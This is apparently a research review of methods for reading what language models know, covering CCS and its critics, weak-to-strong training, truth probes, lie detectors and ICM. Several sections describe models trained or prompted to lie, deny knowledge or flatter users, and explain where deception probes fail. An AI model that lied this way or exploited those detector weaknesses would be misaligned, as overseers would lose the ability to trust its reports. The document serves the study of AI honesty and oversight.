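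The reader did not expect real models to be arranged like this, but thought they might store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Ten independent groups would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, which Burns had considered manageable. A hundred groups would give about 10³⁰. Another reader objected that a network's parameters limit how many features it can compute, but that limit does not apply to the directions a search could return, which are what the example counts.

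The lack of labels for some groups is a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates. A hundred well-chosen labels, one for each group, could narrow even 10³⁰ candidates to one. People could supply a label for a group of claims about politics or the climate, but not for a group of facts that no human knows.

#### How good the evidence was

The team acknowledged that its doubts about the number of features were conceptual and lacked solid empirical support. Its experiments with Alice's stated opinion may have detected only matching words, and it had tried and failed to find the beliefs of characters with particular politics.

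The choice of model was another weakness. Chinchilla had been trained only to predict text, and a reader argued that such a model contains only simulations of the people who write text, so it has no knowledge of its own to find. A member of the team replied that they had originally wanted to study models trained by reinforcement learning and watch coherent beliefs develop as the models became more like agents, but they ran into problems with CCS first. The team member agreed that the lack of such models was a significant limitation, but still expected simulated beliefs to cause problems in models trained that way.

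Another participant doubted that the model would treat truth as one belief system among many. In the participant's example, a mother bakes cookies, the father secretly eats them all, and their children walk into the kitchen expecting some. To predict the next sentence, a model has to represent that the cookies are gone, even though the children believe otherwise. The participant argued that the simplest way to handle many stories and speakers is to keep one description of reality and store everything else as small departures from it.

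If models work this way, truth has a special position that a method could look for. The example does not establish that they do, because the empty kitchen is a fact within a story, and a model might build a new "reality" for every text it reads. But it makes it less obvious that a model would represent its own view just as it represents everyone else's.

### What would have changed the critics' minds

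The DeepMind team listed three results that would make it substantially more optimistic about consistency-based methods:

1. A demonstration, from a model's internal mechanisms, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates.
2. An unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will find the agent's own knowledge.
3. An objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

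A new method could beat PCA's accuracy by ten points and be unaffected by "Banana" and "Shed" without meeting any of these conditions. This follows from the argument about simulated agents, since a well-informed character and the model itself could give the same answers throughout a test set.

One of the team's main disagreements with Burns and colleagues was over the need for an objective check. Burns planned to list the truth-like features and then choose among them, which works only if the list includes the model's own knowledge. The team saw no evidence that CCS had recovered that knowledge.

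In a talk on the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, Varma suggested trying to meet these conditions by using interpretability to look for structural differences between truth and other features. Besides the order in which a model computes beliefs, he mentioned to Filan the possibility that a model represents only its own beliefs linearly, but he added that there were no current candidates for this kind of structure.

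Filan mentioned that an agent's beliefs can also be identified by how it bets. A model may write text that reflects a character's mistaken belief, but its own beliefs should affect what it does when it has something to gain. Betting could therefore provide the objective check, except that a model trying to deceive its users might bet in a way that hides its beliefs.

The team was divided on how tractable these problems were. It also called for better test settings, as Burns had done a year earlier.

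### The case for continuing

#### Labels are missing where they matter most

The original reason for wanting an unsupervised method still holds despite the criticism of CCS. People can label questions that they can answer, but a superhuman model would be most useful, and hardest to check, on questions that they can't. Farquhar and colleagues noted that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labeling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows, and concluded that it was unclear whether supervised or unsupervised methods faced the harder problem.

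A commenter replied on the companion post that the number of labels may matter less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth corresponds to a single direction, a labeled probe with a complexity penalty should find it, because reporting the truth is simpler than working out what a human would think. If the representation is complicated, most unsupervised methods will struggle too. The commenter thought that adding any available labels could only make a method more likely to work, and that leaving them out would mainly be useful for validation, since a method that needs the labels to perform well has probably overfitted to them.

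Burns agreed that leaving labels out was mostly useful for validation, but thought unsupervised methods could avoid relying on simplicity by combining enough properties that only truth has them all. However, the beliefs of simulated agents also have the logical properties, so at least one property in the combination would have to be non-logical.

Varma described a practical middle course to Filan. Researchers could combine consistency rules with labels on questions whose answers they know, and collect better labels wherever the probe fails. The probe would then seldom have to generalise far from its training data. He expected this to work fairly well up to some point. Beyond it, a model may use concepts that have no short description in human language, and there is less reason to expect a linear probe to find them. A more complex probe might find them, but it could also do so much computation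 of its own that its answers reveal little about the model.

#### Success in practice may be enough

Burns assumed a model that does not try to hide its representations, which excludes the worst case. So failures on deliberately misleading data do not settle whether a method like CCS could be useful.

However, this argument weakens the one about missing labels. The DeepMind team thought that supervision was probably feasible in many average-case situations and was a good place to start. Avoiding labels matters more closer to the worst case, where a model may be able to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Consistency-based methods are therefore most valuable between these extremes, when people can't supply the answers but the model isn't working against them. Burns's future news-predicting model would be such a case. Much of the disagreement depends on how many of the real problem's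 cases are of this kind, which is a matter of judgment.

Another commenter raised a problem that affects even a probe that works well at first. If developers reward a model whenever the probe rates its answers as true, training may produce answers that fool the probe instead of true ones. This is more likely if the probe relies on incidental features of today's networks. Burns accepted that the proposal was not robust enough to train against, but thought it captured a large part of the difficulty and could still provide something like a superhuman source of answers. Developers could avoid much of this training pressure by using the probe only to test models, not to reward them.

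#### CCS was only a prototype

Burns described CCS as a prototype and expected many easy improvements. The approach had already gone through several versions. An early one based on PCA eventually worked in some cases, Burns later replaced it with the bimodal search, and CCS came after that. Abandoning the approach because one version was disappointing would have ended it well before CCS.

Filan had been enthusiastic about CCS but had never expected the literal method to work. He was attracted to the strategy of adding consistency rules until only beliefs could satisfy them all. CCS used a single rule, so its failure is weak evidence against that strategy.

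If the failure of CCS is weak evidence about its successors, so was its apparent early success, which drew much of the interest in the family. The DeepMind team thought CCS provided no positive evidence for later methods of the same kind, even in the average case. The argument about simulated agents also applies to those methods, whatever happened to CCS.

### When a low chance is worth taking

Someone can think an approach will probably fail and still be right to fund it. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

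Suppose that a reliable way to read a model's superhuman knowledge would be worth 1,000 units. A research team costs 10 units, which is the value of what it would otherwise have produced. If every other approach fails, the team has a 3 per cent chance of finding such a method. If another approach succeeds, the team's work adds nothing. Writing s for the chance that another approach succeeds, the expected net gain is

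0.03 × (1 − s) × 1,000 − 10

The table compares this team with one that only refines CCS and has a 0.5 per cent chance.

| Chance that another approach succeeds | Team exploring new methods | Team refining CCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | −5 |
| 50% | +5 | −7.5 |
| 80% | −4 | −9 |

The exploring team is worth funding as long as the chance of a substitute is below two thirds, even though the team will fail 97 times in 100 when it is needed. Refining CCS is never worth funding in this example.

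The 3 per cent must be the chance of success when the substitutes have already failed. If labeled probes fail because models represent truth in a complicated way, unsupervised probes are likely to fail for the same reason. If the chance were 1 per cent instead of 3, the expected benefit could never exceed the cost of 10. The formula also leaves out the harm a probe would do if it read a simulated character's beliefs and gave false reassurance.

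Additional teams would add less than the first one, because many of their ideas would overlap. The example is therefore a stronger argument for keeping a few people on the problem than for adding the dozens who had wanted to start work on CCS.

### What the researchers did next

In the same month as the DeepMind critique, Burns, who had moved to OpenAI, published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They asked whether a strong model can learn from a less capable supervisor. This approach drops the requirement to avoid labels but keeps the aim of extracting knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

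They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

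If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model reaches 70 per cent with weak labels and 80 per cent with correct ones, the share of the gap recovered is 10/20, or half.

When trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss that encouraged confident predictions, which can help the strong model disagree with wrong labels, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues presented the methods as a proof of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

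Training on weak labels also made the correct answers easier to find with a linear probe. Probes trained with correct labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy on the original strong model and 78 per cent on the same model after training on the weak labels. The team suggested that such training could prepare a model for simpler probing methods.

The problem of simulated beliefs takes another form here, because a future model that is very good at predicting people could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, and training on the weak labels wouldn't penalise it for that. GPT-4's original training had not taught it to imitate small language models, so the problem may be harder in future than the experiments suggest. The tasks may also have been unusually easy, because the strong models had probably seen similar questions answered correctly in their training text.

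The plan still included consistency, which Burns and colleagues listed among the properties that could help identify the right answers without labels, along with being natural for the model and able to contradict a mistaken supervisor. Burns had therefore moved on from CCS but kept the idea behind it.

Varma turned to interpretability, and by April 2024 he was the technical lead of DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. The goal of doing without labels also survived. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) returned to it with a method that does not use probes. Its co-authors included Burns and Roger, who had been one of the first critics of CCS.

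## How far labelled probes reach beyond human labels

Researchers who stop looking for truth without labels can go back to training ordinary probes on statements people can check and applying them to statements people can't. This approach depends on the probe's direction representing the same thing in the new statements.

Christiano and colleagues had already warned that checkable statements may not separate what is true from what people believe. They may not separate truth from what the model would say, either. But a linear probe can find only what the model already represents as a direction, so there may be fewer wrong properties for it to learn. Researchers can partly test whether a probe tracks truth beyond its human labels by training it on statements where truth, human belief and the model's answers agree, then scoring it on statements where they differ.

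Early results were mixed. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark then showed that linear probes could carry over between topics and sentence structures. The choice of layer may partly explain the trouble with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. But between layers 4 and 10 it classified true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true, and it handled them well only from the middle layers onwards.

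### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Alex Mallen and colleagues built a more demanding test for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. This produced 96 of the "quirky" models mentioned earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob.

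Bob's errors follow rules. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and assumes that a region's most populous city is its capital. Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. The easiest quarter of the questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, so the probes had to generalize to harder questions and untruthful outputs at once. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the team measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered.

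The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the correct ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53. The ceiling is a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.87 on hard questions.

| Probe | Uses labels | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% | – |
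| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% | – |
| Difference in means | Yes | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 60% | – |
| CCS | No | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast differences | No | 54% | 36% |

Every method recovered more than half the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. The fairest comparison is between CCS and logistic regression on contrast pairs, because both use the same activations. Labels added 21 points in that comparison. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

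The last column shows the results of testing Burns's idea that users of CCS could add unanswerable questions to the training data. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, its share of the gap fell from 54 to 15 per cent, even though they used correct labels to orient the probe. They concluded that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One possible explanation is that the probe can find a second consistent feature in the combined data, the answer that the named character would give, which matches the truth for Alice but not for Bob.

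The unsupervised probes were also more sensitive to wording. With Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt template with a varied mixture reduced CCS from 67 per cent to −1 per cent, slightly below the floor, and PCA from 59 to 6. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52 per cent and PCA to 64.

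Labeled probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers, even though they had looked accurate on Alice's questions. The unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, had the advantage of rarely doing this, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. To avoid the later layers, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the training questions. They also suggested looking for a labeled method that, like CCS and PCA, rarely follows Bob's answers.

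A developer may not need the right answer if a detector can warn that the model's output is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged departures from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94.

These results come from small models that learned their errors in a short round of fine-tuning. The correct answers remained easy to read, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98 per cent of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the best probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap, down from 76. A model trained from the beginning to give false answers might be harder to read.

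### Harder questions of another kind

The hard questions in the quirky datasets are like the easy ones but with larger numbers or smaller towns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* instead increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes trained on the locations of single cities worked well on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

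A probe trained on the two-city version of the same counting task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. One trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so a linear probe could recover much of the answer, but not along the direction learned from the shorter lists. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, although here even probes trained on three-operation sums did poorly.

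Studies that vary the subject rather than the difficulty disagree about how well probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, including across logical transformations. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes transferred poorly between most tasks and that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It proposes that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work on only a few, and that a probe usually picks up a mixture. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) generally worked on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model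 gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each.

That result shows that a shared direction exists, but Ying and colleagues needed examples of sycophantic lying to find it. Researchers can't add examples of a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to tell whether two probes detect the same thing. For probes with weights a and b, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, they calculated

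aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 per cent. Ordinary cosine similarity counts thousands of dimensions in which activations barely change, which is another reason for caution about Roger's 20 perpendicular CCS probes.

The evidence is also mixed when the model itself, rather than a probe, is trained on easy questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes work in which training on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, and other work in which hard data did better.

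### From true statements to lies

A model may repeat a falsehood because it is mistaken, so many researchers now try to detect lying or deception instead of false statements. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The label depended on the instruction, so the probe was meant to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading. It also reports that later work found such probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

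In the original headline result, the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method averages those scores over the whole answer. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers on the role-playing test.

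Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes lies that models told because of a prompt and lies from models trained to tell them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one setting in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer. In another setting, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe and an older method based on asking the model unrelated questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

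Some of those failures may come from the benchmark, which labels a correct answer as a lie if its answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the answers in the setting where models choose a different answer under pressure. It disagreed with the key in 34 per cent of the cases labeled as lies, compared with 13 per cent of those labeled as honest.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore built 13 models whose lies they could verify more closely. Some had learned that the user is a woman but that they should deny knowing this. These models use the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, they reason that they know it, then deny knowing it in their answer.

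They tested four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honesty instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
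| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes kept more of their ability to detect lies than their balanced accuracy suggests. An AUROC of 0.75 means they still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds on ordinary conversations, and those thresholds no longer separated lies from honest answers. A user without examples of the new kind of lie would have no good way to choose new thresholds.

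The fourth detector, another model that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favors this detector because Cooney and colleagues kept only models and answers whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They concluded that current detectors might help with a wider audit but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

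### Characters and conversations

The DeepMind team had worried that CCS would find the beliefs of a simulated character, and labeled probes can have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the sun circles the earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

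Most earlier probes seemed to work when each answer was kept with the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could succeed in that setup by detecting the character prompt, which always came with a false answer. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In another test, only the false answer was formatted as instructed, for example with square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

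| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below 0.5 mean that a probe ranked the false answers as more truthful than the true ones. These probes had apparently learned, at least in part, to detect whether the model was following instructions.

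The last row shows a new probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, but von Klinski and colleagues labeled both possible answers by whether they were correct, so the probe can't track obedience to the prompt instead of truth. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because it had not trained on them. But the team designed the probe after studying how the others failed, so a test made by someone else would be more convincing.

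Once researchers notice that a probe has learned obedience, they can add labeled examples that separate obedience from truth. With CCS, which uses no labels, they would have to change the data or the loss and hope that truth became more prominent. But adding examples works only for distractors that someone has noticed. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests for known distractors, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

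A single conversation can reverse a labeled direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using basic factual questions. They included prompts announcing an "opposite day" on which every answer should be wrong, so that the probe could not simply detect the expected answer. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

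The model's own answers changed too, from 78 per cent correct on the chakra questions to none. When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues took this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in belief. CCS was usually worse than chance on questions about the conversation and, unlike the labelled probe, was also unreliable on general questions.

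### Knowing when a model is lying

All these lie detectors need examples that researchers can confidently call lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples are scarce, especially examples of strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this with an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators without reasoning about what the predators believe.

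Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a story. It may have been writing a liar's dialogue, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

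A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had trouble getting it to stop saying so. Calling that claim a lie assumes that Gemini still represented itself as Gemini, which was the question.

Even when researchers train a model to lie, they still have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, and these may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. Relying on the model's written reasoning has the same drawback, because it misses any deception that the model does not put into words.

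### Questions that nobody has answered

None of these experiments tested a probe on questions whose answers no human knew. Mallen and colleagues explain that they would have had no way to score the probe on such questions, and even the hardest quarter of their questions had known answers.

The experiments can therefore distinguish truth from Bob's mistakes, a flat-earther's beliefs and obedience to a prompt, but not from what a well-informed person would say. The original CCS experiments and Canavan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of labeled and unsupervised methods have the same limit.

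Researchers could get somewhat closer to testing whether a probe reaches beyond human knowledge by recording its answers before anyone knows the correct ones. They might ask about the result of an experiment that is still running, or a mathematical conjecture that someone later proves or refutes. Correct answers on many such questions would be evidence that it does. Wrong answers would be harder to interpret, because the model may not have encoded the correct ones.

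## Testing the unsupervised methods that came later

Most of the unsupervised methods that followed CCS have the model label a set of examples and search for labels that fit together, without using its activations. The best known is internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. CCS had beaten the models' own answers by four points, whereas ICM did about as well as training on correct labels. The team found this suspicious, so they deleted the labels from the files and reran ICM in case it had trained on them by accident.

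### How ICM works

ICM starts with a list of unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and searches for the best way to label each one "true" or "false". Every complete assignment of labels, D, gets a score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researcher hides the label yᵢ of one claim xᵢ, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. After doing this for every claim, the researcher adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, as when two different answers to the same problem are both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

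Labeling everything "true" would make each label easy to predict, but it would produce many contradictions. Labels can also avoid contradictions without following a single standard, as Wen and colleagues show with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. If a claim and its reverse must have opposite labels, only four of the 16 possible assignments remain. Two favor honest behavior in one pair and dishonest behavior in the other, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two apply one standard throughout, and the ordinary meaning of "harmless" makes one more probable than the other. Because the labels are ordinary words, nobody has to decide afterwards which side means "true", as they do with CCS.

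A thousand claims can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so ICM only searches for a good assignment:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. The search can also return to labeled claims and correct them.
3. Give it the label that the model considers more probable in light of the others.
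4. If this contradicts an earlier label, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T gradually decreases.

The last step helps the search escape a poor early assignment. With the published settings, it accepts a drop of 2 about 82 per cent of the time at the start and 21 per cent after 1,000 steps.

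Researchers can then use the labels as examples in a prompt or as training data. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples for Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B on the rest. For the last row, Wen and colleagues put the labeled examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
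| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63 |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

On Alpaca, ICM outperformed a model trained on human labels. Each training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four, so the result shows only that ICM predicted the majority's opinion better than a model trained on individual opinions did.

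The team also used 5,000 pairs of answers labeled by a version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during further training. On average, the resulting assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. ICM's reward model slightly outperformed one trained on the same number of human labels with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but was less accurate on average with Claude 4 Sonnet.

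### Cheaper methods that do nearly as well

The gap of 10 to 28 points between CCS and ICM doesn't show that ICM has a better objective, because CCS trains one linear probe, whereas ICM supplied labels for fine-tuning the whole model. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared CCS with a probe inspired by mutual predictability. This probe did about as well as CCS and often came close to the supervised ceiling. They thought the two objectives had similar effects, since both push examples away from the boundary between "true" and "false".

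They also compared ICM with simpler baselines. The simplest, a prompt with randomly labeled examples, closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labeled examples. Much of ICM's apparent success therefore did not depend on finding the right labels.

In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model first labels a random subset of claims without any examples. The researcher puts eight of these predictions in a new prompt, half "true" and half "false", and has the model label another subset. Those labels become the examples for the final prompt, which may contain 128 of them. The team also tried a consistent version, which labels the model's most confident answer to a question "true" and every answer that contradicts it "false" before each new round. This version recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap in prompting and 91 to 99 per cent of the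 corresponding gap in fine-tuning.

Bootstrapping is also much faster than ICM. Each ICM step hides every existing label in turn, so labeling n claims takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 claims. Those runs took hours with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of ICM, but Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping and logical consistency were the most useful parts. The disagreement resembles the one over CCS and PCA. Bootstrapping doesn't compute a mutual predictability score, but it chooses each new label by conditioning on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels mutually predictable. Its success shows that ICM's compute-intensive search can be replaced, but it doesn't show that coherence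 is irrelevant.

Some details of the original evaluation made ICM look better than it was. The prompts ended in a space, which may have hurt the model's zero-shot answers. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a phrase ending in a space is most often followed by a number. On the blogger task, the follow-up team measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75 per cent instead of 65, and a ceiling of 78 instead of 80. That reduces the gap that elicitation could close from 15 points to three, although the team was unsure how much of the difference came from the prompt.

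On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key. It required all answers to a question with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London and Rome are both among the wrong answers. If the model recognises one of them as wrong, the rule makes it label the other wrong answers correctly too. If a question had four wrong answers and the model had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each, it would recognise at least one 94 per cent of the time. Because it used the answer key, the method was not fully unsupervised, and the 90.9 per cent result is partly suspect.

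The follow-up team also failed to reproduce ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to 46 per cent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Other researchers told the team they had similar trouble, although one of ICM's creators had replicated the original findings with separate code on another model.

When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell nearly to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that large training runs teach a model something new, and that labels drawn from the model's existing abilities can't do this.

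### Labels that fit together without being true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

A coherent set is therefore one the model can compress well. They prove that favoring such sets is a form of regularization, and that it gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation, so in effect the supervision comes from its training text. If that text mostly repeats a misconception, the model's probabilities may favor it too.

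ICM differs from this definition in a way that matters for telling truth from a consistent falsehood. Suppose a model gives a probability of 89 per cent to two claims both being true, 9 per cent to both being false and 1 per cent to each mixed case. The joint probability of "both true" is about ten times that of "both false". Mutual predictability instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other. Each label in "both true" has a probability of 0.89/0.90, or 0.989, which gives a product of 0.98. Each label in "both false" has a probability of 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, which gives 0.81. "Both true" now scores only 1.2 times as high, because the score depends mainly on how strongly the labels support each other. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry among philosophers, that beliefs which justify one another may be circular.

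In practice, the model's own predictions guide the search from the start, so it does not choose freely among coherent views. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. But the method did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no basis for connecting poetic quality with that word, and searching for coherent labels could not provide one.

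In a comment below the announcement by Wen and colleagues, a reader who had replicated ICM reported trying it on a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. The model's explanation of its labels was that they separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. The reader compared this to PCA finding a major source of variation. A model's explanation of its own labels is weak evidence of how it chose them, but the outcome resembles the COPA result, where the most consistent direction tracked pleasantness.

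### The 2026 stress tests

Farquhar and colleagues had shown that distractors could mislead CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested whether newer methods could handle three problems likely to arise in real use: features more prominent than truth, training data with few examples of one answer, and questions that should get an uncertain answer. They compared these methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models without any chatbot training.

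| Method | How it works | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's scores for "true" and "false" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same after examples that the model has labeled | None |
| CCS and PCA | Train a probe on contrast pairs from the task | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains a probe on statements comparing two numbers | Easy questions |
| Combined loss | Adds the CCS loss on the task to a supervised loss on easy questions | Easy questions |
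| Ensembles | Add up the scores of many random probes or PCA directions | None or easy questions |

The baselines were random probes and prompts with randomly labeled examples. Probes and prompts with correct labels served as ceilings. In place of ICM, the team tested bootstrapping, which needs less compute and has similar accuracy.

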